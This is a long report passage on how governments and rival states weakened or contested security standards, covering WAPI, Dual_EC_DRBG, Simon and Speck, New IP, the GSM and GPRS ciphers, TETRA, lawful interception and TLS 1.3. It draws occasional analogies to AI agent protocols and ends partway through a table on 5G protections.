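The worst flaw in WEP, the first encryption for Wi-Fi, was an ordinary engineering mistake that required no government interference. WEP combined a network's secret key with a short number that each packet carried unencrypted, and fed both into a cipher called RC4. In 2001 the cryptographers Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that some of those numbers leaked information about the key, so an eavesdropper who collected enough packets could recover it. US export rules had encouraged short 40-bit keys, but longer ones would not have helped much, because the work of the attack grows only in proportion to the key's length.

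The IEEE, the engineers' association that writes the Wi-Fi standards, approved a replacement called 802.11i in 2004. It used the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) instead of RC4 (Ellinger, 2006). NIST had chosen AES, designed by two Belgians, in an open international competition.

China's government had already announced in December 2003 that all wireless network equipment sold in the country must use a Chinese standard, WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI). Foreign firms could get the technology only by working with one of about two dozen Chinese companies that the government had selected. Cromer (2005), in *China's WAPI Policy*, notes that China justified the rule on security grounds but that it was unclear whether WAPI was more secure. Outsiders could not check this because the cipher was secret.

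When WAPI uses certificates, the device and the access point each present one, and a separate server checks both. This can protect a laptop from a fake access point with a familiar name, but it can also let whoever runs the server see which device connected where. 802.11i can provide similar mutual checks in company networks, so this protection was also available there without WAPI.

The United States treated the WAPI mandate as a trade barrier. Secretary of State Colin Powell and two other senior officials wrote to Beijing, and Intel, Texas Instruments and Broadcom announced that they would stop selling affected products in China after 31 May 2004, according to Consortium Standards Bulletin (2019). In April 2004, after talks between the two governments, the US Trade Representative's office announced that China had agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely. Equipment makers also had a practical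 objection. Tech Monitor reported that, by the IEEE's count, WAPI would leave more than 200 million existing Wi-Fi devices unsupported.

China then took WAPI to ISO through a fast-track procedure. EE Times reported that ISO withdrew the proposal and put it on a slower track, while 802.11i stayed on the fast one, and that the Chinese delegation walked out of a meeting in Germany in protest. Both proposals went to a ballot, and in March 2006 only eight of 25 national members supported WAPI. Its advocates accused their American rivals of "dirty tricks", according to China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected*. China appealed, and in June it also walked out of the appeal meeting, according to Route Fifty's *More WiFi* (2006).

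Resistance to WAPI grew because its cipher, SMS4, was secret, according to an IEEE document described in Vumetric's *ISO rejects China's WAPI wireless security protocol* (2006). China declassified SMS4 in January 2006. *Re: ISO rejects WAPI (for now)* (Johnston, 2006), a March post to a cryptography mailing list, noted that the cipher was available in Chinese. The January release left experts in other countries a few weeks to examine it before the vote. Competition for international approval had forced China to disclose the cipher, which the domestic mandate had not done, but the disclosure came too late to change the result.

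Openness might not have been enough anyway, because 802.11i had the support of chipmakers, worked with the rest of the Wi-Fi standard and was already used in products. Open review didn't make 802.11i flawless, either. Experts had been free to study the way it sets up keys for thirteen years when the researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on it in 2017.

WAPI survived in Chinese phones. Before 2009, China approved no handsets that connected to the internet over Wi-Fi, so foreign makers had to disable the function, according to a WTO paper on technical barriers to trade. The government set up a process for approving such phones that year, as Chinese carriers launched third-generation networks, including one using the home-grown TD-SCDMA standard. In practice, the process required phones to support WAPI as well as ordinary Wi-Fi security. The first iPhone officially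 sold in China, in 2009, had no Wi-Fi, and a version with both security systems followed in 2010.

The rivalry did not weaken the international protection. 802.11i would almost certainly have replaced WEP without China's challenge, and there is little sign that the challenge slowed it. The dispute hurt Chinese customers more. They went without Wi-Fi on their phones for several years, though phone companies' interests may partly explain that, and then paid for a second security system that many of them had little use for.

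### Ciphers and the people who choose the constants

SMS4's secrecy gave other countries a clear reason to distrust it, but a published algorithm can also hide a weakness, as the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG showed. Encryption depends on unpredictable numbers because anyone who can predict them can often work out the keys. The NSA promoted the generator in the mid-2000s, and both ISO and NIST included it in their standards.

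The standard fixed two points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number *s*. It computes the point *sQ* and releases most of one coordinate as its random output. It then computes *sP* and takes its next secret number from that. Suppose that the person who chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Multiplying the output point by *d* gives

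*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

which reveals the next secret number, and with it everything the generator will produce until someone reseeds it. The generator holds back 16 bits of the coordinate, so an attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. To anyone who doesn't know *d*, the output looks almost random.

Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described this possibility in 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing *d*, and nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew it. The standard included an optional method for generating fresh points, which would have removed the danger. NIST kept the generator after the warning. In 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. NIST then advised against its use and dropped it from its guidance in 2014.

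Someone else apparently exploited the weakness too. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers discovered that an intruder had replaced the firewalls' value of *Q* in 2012, which would have let the intruder read traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect. A design that can give one government secret access can also give it to anyone who manages to change one constant.

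In this case a state did remove a protection, but a contest over standards is a weak explanation for it. The NSA wanted to read other people's communications, and would have wanted to whether or not China or Europe had offered a competing generator. Geopolitical rivalry explains the motive much better than it explains what happened in the committee, where the problem was that too few members objected.

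In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices with little computing power. The United States proposed them to SC 27, the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee for information security. Experts from allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, resisted, and some delegates complained that the NSA would not properly explain its design choices. Reuters reported in 2017 that the NSA had agreed to drop all but the strongest versions. In 2018 the subcommittee ended the project to standardize them.

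By then cryptographers had published many attacks on shortened versions of Simon and Speck but no practical attack on the full ones. The opponents objected to the sponsor as much as to the ciphers. That was defensible after Dual_EC_DRBG, since there were alternatives and a hidden flaw could do very serious harm. But rejection by one committee is an imperfect barrier, because a sponsor can succeed through another committee in the same organisation. The ISO/IEC subcommittee that handles radio tags published standards for using both cipher families in the same year.

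The distrust affected one product, Android. Google's engineers had added Speck to the Linux operating system in 2018 so that the cheapest Android phones, which ran AES too slowly, could encrypt their storage. After the objections, they abandoned Speck and designed another method, Adiantum, around a cipher from an academic cryptographer. Until Google announced Adiantum in February 2019, Android exempted those slow phones from its encryption requirement. The switch delayed encryption for their users by some months but gave them a method that more people were willing to trust.

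China has had more success with its ciphers by settling for publication without endorsement from the IETF. RFC 8998, published in March 2021, describes how to use SM4 and other Chinese algorithms in TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. SM4 was formerly called SMS4, and is the cipher that once counted against WAPI. The IETF publishes its standards as RFCs, but this one came from an independent author at the Chinese company Ant Group, and it states that the IETF does not endorse the algorithms for this use. Its purpose is to help products work together when they need these algorithms, which Chinese rules increasingly require.

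TLS makes this kind of compromise easy. When a browser contacts a website, it lists the ciphers it accepts and the site picks one. A browser that leaves SM4 off its list will never use it, so people who distrust SM4 lose nothing when it is added as an option. Optional features are usually weak, but making a cipher optional can be safer than requiring it.

Governments can still make an optional cipher compulsory at home. The international mobile standards had accepted ZUC as one choice among several, but China's industry ministry informally announced in 2012 that fourth-generation mobile networks there could use only domestic algorithms such as ZUC, according to the think tank ECIPE. If one country's servers support only SM4 and another's clients support only AES, a gateway between them has to decrypt and re-encrypt each message. Whoever runs the gateway can then read everything, so users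 lose end-to-end protection even if both ciphers are sound. Agent protocols that negotiate their security methods could have the same problem.

### New IP

In September 2019 Huawei, two state-owned Chinese carriers and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to begin work on a new network design. They called it New IP, after the Internet Protocol (IP), which carries data across the internet in separately addressed packets. They argued that the existing protocol would struggle to connect satellites, factories and ordinary networks, could not guarantee that data would arrive on time, and lacked built-in security. They also wanted the ITU to take responsibility for designing future networks from the top down, which would have moved much of the work away from the IETF.

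New IP addressed a real security problem. A computer can put a false source address on its packets, which makes some attacks hard to trace. Network operators can block many false addresses, but the Internet Protocol doesn't require it. New IP's sponsors proposed ways to verify who was sending traffic and to stop an attack near its source. Researchers in the United States had published similar ideas in 2008 in the Accountable Internet Protocol, which would let a machine under attack signal the sender's network hardware to stop.

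Critics saw the same functions as tools for governments. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2020 that the design would include a "shut up command" that let a central part of the network cut off an address. If packets also carried a verified identity, a state that controlled its carriers could find and silence a speaker. Countries including Britain, Sweden and the United States objected. Huawei replied that it was developing New IP purely to meet technical needs, that the design had no form of control built in, and that engineers from anywhere could take part.

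Neither side could settle the matter from the text, because there was no complete specification. The proposal consisted mostly of presentations and outlines, which left open who could issue a command to stop traffic and whether the traffic's sender could appeal. Huawei's answer was weak on this point, because a company can truthfully say that it has built no control into a design and still leave an opening for the government that deploys it. But the critics often treated a possible use as the intended one.

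The IETF told the ITU that it saw no evidence that existing protocols could not evolve to meet the needs cited for New IP, and that parallel work would duplicate the IETF's own. By the end of 2020 the ITU's study groups had not agreed to take up New IP, and the assembly that sets their programme, delayed by the pandemic until 2022, did not adopt it either. Some of New IP's themes continued under other names, including Huawei's "IPv6+". The wider argument about the ITU's role also continued. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) opposes expanding the ITU's authority over network architecture.

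The sponsors lost mainly because they needed agreement from governments that distrusted them, and because the standards body's approval would not have made anyone replace the equipment and software the internet already ran on. No existing protection disappeared, but senders could still use false source addresses, and the discussion about fixing that had turned into one about Chinese control. As with Speck, rivalry may do some of its damage by leading engineers to stop considering useful ideas because of who proposed them. That damage is hard to measure, since the IETF's members might have rejected the same ideas from anyone.

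### Why famous disputes are a poor sample

From these four histories alone, rivalry looks fairly harmless. It delayed the duty of radio systems at sea to interconnect and held up encryption on some cheap phones. It also forced China to publish a secret cipher and made allied experts examine American ciphers more closely. Only the NSA clearly weakened a protection, and it did so without an open contest.

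But these disputes are well known because somebody objected in public. If two governments both want a feature left out, their delegates can omit it without an argument, leaving no walkout or close ballot for historians to study. The same is true when a company drops a proposal before the meeting because it expects a rival state to oppose it.

Counting only the well-known cases can give a badly wrong estimate of how often rivalry removes protections. Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are 100 contests and rivalry removes a protection in 30 of them. If one in ten of those losses becomes famous, along with half of the 70 contests in which the protection survives, historians will know of 3 losses and 35 survivals. They will put the rate of loss at 8 percent instead of 30. The estimate can also be too high. If half the losses become scandals and only a tenth of the survivals attract any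 interest, the known cases will be 15 losses and 7 survivals, a loss rate of 68 percent.

Four cases would be too few to rule out that rivalry often removes safety features, even if they had been drawn at random. If rivalry removed such features in 30 percent of contests, a random sample of four would still have about a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴) of including no losses. These histories are better evidence of how rivalry can remove safety features and what protects against it.

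The records are also uneven. Much of the account of the Berlin conference comes from an American ambassador who was pleased with the American delegation. Most of the English-language record on WAPI comes from US officials, companies and trade journalists, who had little reason to dwell on WEP's failure or on the merits of checking an access point's identity. Chinese committee papers might support a different explanation of the ISO members' votes.

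A better test would take every security proposal that a standards body received over some period, including routine ones, and compare those that divided rival states with those that did not. Simcoe's study of IETF drafts did something similar for commercial conflict and delay. Nobody seems to have done this for geopolitical conflict and safety features, and it would be hard because the data would still omit proposals that delegates never submitted.

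## Case histories of government access: mobile encryption and lawful interception

Mobile phone encryption was weakened with much less publicity than the fights over WAPI and New IP, which involved open walkouts and ballots. Governments that were mostly allies settled the matter in closed committees, and the public learned what they had agreed from engineers who spoke decades later and from researchers who analyzed the ciphers. In the 1990s governments also began passing laws that required phone companies to build wiretapping into their networks. Agent protocols carry identity checks and records of what people do, so governments could seek both to weaken their security and to require built-in access.

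### Effective key length

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret string of bits called a key. An eavesdropper can always try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A key can be easier to guess than its stated length implies. If ten bits of a 64-bit key are always zero, an eavesdropper has to guess only the other 54, so the effective key length is 54 bits. A weakness in the cipher itself can also shorten the search, but less visibly.

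The table shows how long a computer that tests a billion keys a second would take to try them all.

| Key length | Where it comes up | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | First proposal for GSM | About 10²² years |
| 80 bits | TEA1, as stated | 38 million years |
| 64 bits | GSM and GPRS, as stated | 585 years |
| 54 bits | GSM, in effect | 7 months |
| 48 bits | Britain's reported request for GSM | 3 days |
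| 40 bits | GEA-1, in effect | 18 minutes |
| 32 bits | TEA1, in effect | 4 seconds |

Computers in the 1980s were far slower, but lengthening a key from 48 to 54 bits multiplied an eavesdropper's work by 64, just as it does today.

### GSM: a quarrel among allies

GSM, the second-generation (2G) mobile standard, began in the 1980s as a project of Western European telephone administrations. It encrypts calls on the radio link between the phone and the base station with a cipher later named A5/1. In January 2014 four engineers from the project told the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* that political pressure had weakened this encryption (Færaas, 2014, *We Were Pressured to Weaken the Mobile Security in the 80's*).

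The experts first proposed a 128-bit key, which they expected to stay secure for 15 years. Jan Arild Audestad, of the Norwegian operator Telenor, recalled that the British asked for 48 bits and that the West Germans objected because they wanted protection from East German spying. According to Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK*, the two sides compromised on a 64-bit key whose last ten bits were always zero. Thomas Haug, one of GSM's main architects, said a British delegate had told him that the secret services wanted to eavesdrop more easily, which The Local's *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* (2014) also reported. *How GCHQ kept the world's cellphones insecure* (2014), a blog post that quotes the interviews, gives the more specific motive that Britain did not want an Asian country, which the engineers did not name, to escape surveillance.

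These recollections were published a quarter of a century after the events, a few months after Edward Snowden's leaks drew wide attention to surveillance, and Haug's account of the motive is second-hand. They do fit a much older source, a June 1994 newsgroup post titled *A5* by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson. Citing unnamed contacts, Anderson wrote that NATO's signals agencies had had a "terrific row" over GSM in the mid-1980s, with the Germans in favour of strong encryption. In 1998, American researchers found the ten zeros in keys from GSM SIM cards, which is physical evidence of the compromise itself. The shortened key is therefore well established, but the evidence for the British motive is mostly people's memories of what they were told.

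Export rules may explain part of it. Computing notes that Western controls would have kept phones with 128-bit encryption out of communist Eastern Europe. But governments wrote those controls largely to keep strong encryption away from countries they wanted to eavesdrop on, so the commercial and intelligence explanations overlap.

West Germany and Britain were allies against the Eastern bloc, but that rivalry led them to take opposite positions. West Germany bordered the bloc and expected its own calls to be overheard, while Britain seems to have thought more about whose calls it could intercept.

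### A5/2, the export cipher

By the early 1990s, operators far outside Europe wanted GSM. The GSM operators' association worried that export laws would block sales of equipment with the A5/1 cipher, and asked for a second one. The Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE), a closed committee of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), took on the work. It lasted from November 1992 to March 1993, according to ETSI's *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996).

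The requirements were privacy no worse than an ordinary telephone line's and a cipher that national export controls would permit. Before SAGE released A5/2, its members consulted their governments, and six national authorities confirmed that the cipher was suitable. SAGE announced that its mathematical analysis had found no basis for a practical eavesdropping attack, and kept the analysis secret.

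An annex set out which encryption each group of countries would get. Western European countries and full members of COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated their embargo on communist countries, could use A5/1. Some embargoed countries might get GSM with the encryption permanently disabled. A5/2 was for everyone else, mainly countries that were neither close allies nor enemies. These countries had no part in the decision. Writers often describe A5/2 as the cipher for the Eastern bloc, but that was not its main purpose under this policy.

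The policy also called for future phones everywhere to support both ciphers, so that travellers could use foreign networks. This spread the weakness to the people the policy was supposed to protect. A phone used the same kind of key with either cipher, so breaking A5/2 could expose calls encrypted with A5/1, as long as the phone still accepted A5/2.

Cryptographers wrote in 1999 that they expected someone to break A5/2 in real time, and in 2003 others described the danger to A5/1. The industry did not finish removing A5/2 until 2007. *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm* (2010), which is pieced together from meeting reports, attributes most of the delay to unnamed North American operators. That is odd, because American operators should have had A5/1 all along. By then, the equipment already in use was enough to keep the weak cipher in place without any government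 defending it.

A stronger cipher, A5/3, was also slow to reach networks. The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, credited looser export controls with making it possible, according to eWeek. Engineers specified it in 2002, but five years later hardly any network equipment supported it, and manufacturers first tested it on phones and networks together in November 2009.

A5/1 is still in use, although researchers showed around 2010 that they could recover its keys almost in real time. For *A5/1 is in the Air* (2025), Koch, Nettersheim and colleagues recorded more than 565,000 messages in which German base stations assigned phones a cipher, at ten places around Bonn from December 2024 to March 2025. On average, A5/1 accounted for 16 percent of the messages at one large operator, 3 percent at another and 54 percent at the third. Old phones and machines that can't use anything newer may explain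 some of this, and the method does not detect unencrypted connections. West Germany, whose capital was Bonn, argued hardest for strong encryption in the 1980s, yet the compromise cipher was still common around the city almost forty years later.

### GEA-1 and the missing 24 bits

GPRS, which brought the internet to 2G phones, needed its own cipher, so SAGE designed GEA-1 in the first half of 1998. Its instructions called for a cipher that would last at least ten years, protect data about as well as GSM protected calls, and face few export restrictions. SAGE turned these into design criteria that put exportability first and required the cipher to be as strong as that allowed, according to ETSI's *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage* (1998). Six national authorities again confirmed that the cipher was exportable in principle. SAGE called the cipher's security "adequate" for its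 context and kept both the design and the evaluation confidential.

Outsiders published no full analysis of the GPRS encryption algorithm GEA-1 for more than twenty years. Then an anonymous source gave its design to a group of European cryptographers. In *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) found that GEA-1's 64-bit key provides only about 40 bits of security.

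GEA-1 mixes the key into a 64-bit seed and uses the seed to fill three registers of 31, 32 and 33 bits, which then generate the stream of bits that hides the data. The first and third registers hold 64 bits between them and should be able to start in nearly 2⁶⁴ combinations, but they can start in only 2⁴⁰, about one in every 17 million. Nobody could detect this 24-bit loss from the length of the key or the look of the output, which passed all of SAGE's statistical tests for randomness.

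To test whether a 24-bit loss could be accidental, Christof Beierle and colleagues generated a million random pairs of registers with the same lengths. About 99.8 percent of the pairs lost fewer than 5 bits, and the worst lost 9. Of the million pairs, 1,490 lost 5 bits, 366 lost 6 and 86 lost 7, so each further bit was roughly a quarter as likely. If that pattern continues, about one pair in 200 trillion would lose 24. Those are almost the same odds as getting all six numbers in the German lottery twice in a row, a comparison Beierle makes in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021).

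The calculation makes chance a very poor explanation, but it doesn't show who wanted the weakness. Export rules are the most likely reason, given SAGE's own criteria. Beierle and colleagues point to a French decree of 1998 that relaxed the rules for ciphers that anyone could break in 2⁴⁰ attempts, which is exactly the strength of GEA-1. The match is suggestive but imperfect, because that exemption covered use and import, not supply or export, and the same decree separately exempted civilian mobile phones without end-to-end encryption, whatever their key length. Another country's unpublished threshold, or an informal understanding with one of the six authorities, would explain the 40 bits equally well.

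GEA-2 came about a year later, after export rules had eased. It shows no sign of a deliberate weakness, but the team also broke it, with an attack complexity of about 45 bits.

ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013. Beierle and colleagues tested six phones released between 2016 and 2018, including an iPhone XR, a Samsung Galaxy S9 and a Huawei P9 lite, with baseband chips from five manufacturers. All six still supported GEA-1. The practical danger was small by then, since none of the 100 operators in a survey preferred GEA-1 and most internet traffic had a second layer of encryption. But, as with A5/2, a phone that accepted the old cipher could still expose a session that a stronger one had protected. The ban became effective only in January 2021, when the industry's certification scheme began testing that phones refused GEA-1.

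### TEA1, and who knew

TETRA is a European radio standard that police forces, railways and power companies use in more than 120 countries. SAGE designed its ciphers in the 1990s, and ETSI kept them secret. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) extracted the ciphers from a radio and published the first thorough outside analysis in *All cops are broadcasting*. One of the ciphers, TEA1, reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits.

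ETSI does not dispute the reduction in TEA1's strength. ETSI (2023) stated that it had specified TETRA's security with national security agencies, that export controls determined the strength, and that this was not a "backdoor". According to Dark Reading, Wouter Bokslag replied that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had ever advertised TEA1 as weaker than the other 80-bit ciphers. Bokslag's argument is stronger, because export controls can explain why a seller weakens a product but not why it lets a railway company believe it has 80-bit security.

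Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI group responsible for TETRA, told the journalist Kim Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that some members of SAGE came from governments. He said SAGE did not consult the TETRA group about the design, and the group learned of the shortened key only when it received the finished cipher. Equipment makers also knew about the shortened key, under a confidentiality agreement. ETSI at first kept the replacement ciphers secret too, which Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended. It published them only after the researchers had reverse-engineered the old ones, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*.

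### Allies in private, rivals in public

Governments and their experts weakened encryption in all four of these standards, each time in private and among states broadly on the same side. The open contests between rivals, from the Berlin radio conferences to New IP, produced delays and duplicate systems but no comparable loss of protection. This somewhat supports the claim that states trade away protections more often in quiet dealings with allies than in open contests with rivals.

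Alliance seems to matter less than secrecy, though. 

Western European bodies wrote these standards, so the committees would have included allies whatever the outcome. Rivals also influenced the result from outside, because COCOM and the export laws existed because of them. In all four cases, outsiders could not examine the cipher, and the people who got the weaker protection had no delegate on the committee. Dual_EC_DRBG, which was public, shows that publication alone does not guarantee security. But open rivalry does give someone a motive to examine a design closely, as China found with SMS4.

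The comparison is also incomplete because nobody knows how many secret ciphers from other countries have similar weaknesses. Researchers found the weaknesses in GEA-1 and TEA1 because they obtained the designs.

### Wiretapping by law

For most of the twentieth century, police could tap a telephone by attaching a wire to the line. Digital exchanges, call forwarding and mobile phones made that harder. In 1994 the US Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires carriers to be able to isolate a customer's calls and call data and deliver them to an agency with legal authority. The law bars agencies from dictating the design of equipment, and carriers don't have to decrypt what customers have encrypted themselves. It also requires an employee of the carrier to activate each tap.

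Under CALEA, a carrier that follows a published industry standard for interception counts as complying, so technical committees came to work out the details of police access. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended the law to broadband and many internet telephone services in 2005.

European governments did much the same with less debate. In January 1995 the Council of the European Union adopted a list of interception requirements, which it published only in November 1996. ETSI then standardised the handover interface, through which an operator delivers intercepted material, with separate channels for the warrant's details, data about the call and the call's content. 3GPP, the partnership that writes the standards for third-generation and later mobile networks, has included interception in the standards for each generation. Operators must provide interception under national laws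 and licences, and the shared standards make it cheap to build and much the same everywhere.

3GPP's partners include standards organisations from the United States, Europe and China. They have fought over patents and radio technology, but they have had no public dispute on the scale of WAPI over whether the police should have access. In Drezner's terms, lawful interception is a harmonised standard, because the great powers all want it. Rival states can evidently agree quietly when a feature serves governments in general.

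The police have a serious case for interception. A legislature has approved the power, a judge or minister authorises each use, and US courts approve a few thousand wiretaps a year, many of them in drug cases. If carriers could design their networks without regard to warrants, a change of equipment could remove a power that elected representatives had granted.

### Athens

Interception standards require secrecy, so that neither the target nor unauthorised staff can notice a tap. An intruder wants exactly the same thing.

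Unknown people tapped about a hundred mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network from the summer of 2004, around the Athens Olympics, until March 2005. The targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, senior ministers and the mayor of Athens. The computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the case in 2007. The network's Ericsson exchanges came with interception functions, but Vodafone had not bought the separate system that operators use to manage and record legal taps. The intruders secretly installed software that used the functions anyway and sent copies of the calls to prepaid phones.

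Vodafone discovered the software only after it interfered with text messages. The company then removed it, which made the culprits harder to trace. The Greek privacy regulator fined Vodafone €76 million in 2006, and in 2015 Greece issued an arrest warrant for an American who had worked at the US embassy in Athens. If investigators were right, an ally of Greece was responsible, but no court has established who was.

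The interception standard was only partly to blame, since the intruders also needed deep access to the exchanges. But they did not have to invent a way to copy calls unnoticed, because the manufacturer had already supplied one. The network also lacked the records that would have shown who was using this capability.

### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to China's government, a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several large US carriers and might have reached the carriers' systems for court-ordered wiretaps. The following month the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed much of this. The agencies said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and copied information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The hackers had also compromised the private communications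 of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics.

The list of wiretap targets could be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than the calls, because it can reveal which of the service's agents the FBI has discovered.

Later findings made the campaign look larger and the wiretap systems less central to it. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries published a joint advisory that traced the activity to at least 2021 and linked it to three Chinese companies, which they accused of supplying China's military and intelligence services. According to the advisory, the hackers had great success exploiting publicly known flaws in routers and similar equipment. The FBI counted at least 200 affected organisations in the United States and victims in some 80 countries. China denies involvement. The public evidence does not show that the hackers got in through the interception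 systems, so the carriers would probably have suffered a serious breach even without CALEA. But because of the law, the hackers had a particularly valuable collection of data to find once they were inside.

The government's response was inconsistent. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which carriers cannot read and the FBI has complained about for years. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA, which has required carriers to provide access since 1994, also obliges them to secure their networks against unlawful access. The FCC, under new leadership, withdrew the ruling in November 2025 as a misreading of the law, and the carriers' duty to protect that access remains in dispute.

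Interception is a control that has survived because states require it. Carriers gain nothing from it commercially, yet it has outlasted several generations of equipment. By contrast, A5/3, which protected users and which operators could adopt when they liked, took most of a decade to reach even its first joint tests. Athens and Salt Typhoon show that a required control can also become a target, but not how often, because the most successful intrusions remain unknown. Oversight survived only in part, because the laws and standards preserved the government's access better than the records and safeguards around it. Any compulsory register of agents, such as one built on China's agent identity codes, would raise the same question of whether the safeguards would last as well as the access.

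### The IETF declines

Engineers at the IETF faced the issue in 1999, when telephone calls were moving onto the internet and companies expected wiretapping laws to follow. After a long argument by email and at a meeting in Washington, the IETF's leadership announced in RFC 2804, published in May 2000, that the IETF would not consider requirements for wiretapping when writing standards.

The document gives practical reasons and takes no position on whether wiretapping is right. Laws differ from country to country, and the IETF writes one standard for all of them. A wiretapping function makes a protocol more complex, which tends to make it less secure. Where users have not encrypted their traffic, operators can already copy it with ordinary tools. The IETF also encouraged anyone who designed an interception system to publish it, so that others could find its flaws.

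In 2004 Cisco, the largest maker of internet routers, published its interception architecture through the IETF as an informational document rather than a standard. The IETF's refusal to standardize interception kept it out of the protocols that everyone uses, but carriers still had to obey the law, and their suppliers built the required interception features into the equipment they sold them.

### TLS 1.3 and the demand for visibility

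The next dispute involved companies more than police. Under older versions of TLS, many web servers used one long-term key to set up every encrypted session. Anyone with a copy of that key could decrypt the server's traffic, including traffic recorded months earlier. Many banks and other large organisations relied on this, and put copies of their servers' keys on monitoring devices inside their data centres.

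TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in August 2018, ended the practice by requiring fresh keys for each session. A thief who steals the server's long-term key can no longer read old recordings, a property called forward secrecy, but neither can the bank's monitoring device.

In 2016 a representative of large US financial firms asked the IETF working group to keep the old method. The firms owned the servers, the keys and the networks, so in their view the method gave them no access to private data that they did not already have. Regulators expected them to detect fraud and stolen data. When a payment failed, engineers might also need to read the traffic between internal servers to find the fault. Software on each server could keep records instead, but it would be expensive, and an intruder who took over a server could turn it off. That last argument is strong, and it applies equally to an organisation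 that wants to know what its AI agents are sending, because a log kept on an agent's own machine can't be trusted if that machine is compromised.

Opponents replied that nothing in the protocol could confine such a feature to a data centre. A public website could use it too, perhaps because a government had ordered it to, and anyone who stole a server's key could again decrypt all its past traffic. They added that companies could keep using the older TLS 1.2 internally. A later proposal by the engineers Russ Housley and Ralph Droms would have let a server share session keys only if the user's software agreed. Critics feared that websites or governments would refuse service to people whose software didn't. The working group failed to reach consensus at a meeting in London in March 2018, and the proposal went no further.

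Supporters of visibility into encrypted traffic then had a more receptive forum in ETSI, which later that year published a variant of TLS 1.3 in which a server reuses a key that its operator can share with monitoring devices. ETSI called the variant eTLS, then renamed it Enterprise Transport Security after the IETF objected that people would confuse it with TLS. It is part of a larger set of standards for devices that sit between the two ends of a connection. *Redefining Network Security* (Rutkowski and Eriksson, 2021) presents this set as the Middlebox Security Protocol.

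This was forum shopping much as Lerner and Tirole describe it, and the stricter forum, the IETF, kept most of the market, including browsers and large websites. It is hard to say how many organisations use ETSI's version, because an ordinary browser can connect to such a server without detecting the difference. NIST has since tested ways to monitor standard TLS 1.3 inside a company, for example by having each server pass its session keys to a monitoring system. The company then has to manage and protect a large store of keys, but it can still monitor its traffic without changing the protocol for everyone else.

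## Measurements of whether optional security features are used

A security feature can remain in a standard after negotiations and still have no effect because nobody turns it on. This also happens with standards that governments never fought over. So if agents turn out to be working without identity checks, part of that gap would probably exist even without geopolitical rivalry. Researchers have measured similar gaps in mobile networks, on the web and, since 2025, among public MCP servers.

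### Compulsory to build, optional to use

The 5G specifications separate what manufacturers must build from what operators must use. In *Measuring the Deployment of 5G Security Enhancement*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) sorted the radio link's protections by this distinction. Operators must use integrity protection, which detects altered messages, for control messages such as those that register a phone. Equipment must also support encryption for control messages, and both encryption and integrity protection for user data (whatever customers send and receive), but operators may leave all three off. 4G had no integrity protection for user data because its designers worried about the burden on devices.

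Encrypting the subscriber's identity is also optional in 5G. Every subscription has a permanent number, which older phones often sent unencrypted when they joined a network. Anyone with a fake base station could ask nearby phones for their numbers and track the owners. A 5G phone can encrypt the number with a public key that the home operator has stored on the SIM card, so that only that operator can decrypt it. The phone also uses a new key of its own each time, so the encrypted number keeps changing. Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues (2026) explain in the NIST white paper *Protecting Subscriber Identifiers with Subscription Concealed Identifier (SUCI)* that 5G devices and network equipment must support this encryption, but operators decide whether to enable it. The standard also has a "null scheme", in which the phone sends the number in the format for a concealed identity but doesn't encrypt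 it.

Some reasons for leaving protections optional are documented. Encryption adds delay, and according to *Assessing the Latency of Network Layer Security in 5G Networks* (2025), an operator may leave the link behind a base station unprotected if the base station is in a "secure environment". That exception can't explain why concealing identities is optional, because securing a base station's site doesn't protect its radio signals. Governments may have wanted concealment to be optional because police also use fake base stations. In 2019 the EU's counter-terrorism coordinator warned that concealed identities would hinder their use, but this warning is not evidence that police interests made the feature optional.

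### What operators switched on

Nie and colleagues tested three operators in Beijing by recording a Samsung S20's control messages over three days while it repeatedly registered, exchanged texts and made calls. All three operators used the null scheme, so an eavesdropper could read the permanent number, and none protected the integrity of user data.

Eleftherakis, Otim and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Privacy in 5G Stand Alone Networks*, ran similar tests on private networks that one large operator had built in a Spanish city. Three were standalone, using 5G equipment throughout, and a fourth was non-standalone, with 5G radios connected to a 4G core. The table compares the Beijing operators with the three standalone Spanish networks.

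| Protection | Rule for operators | Beijing | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
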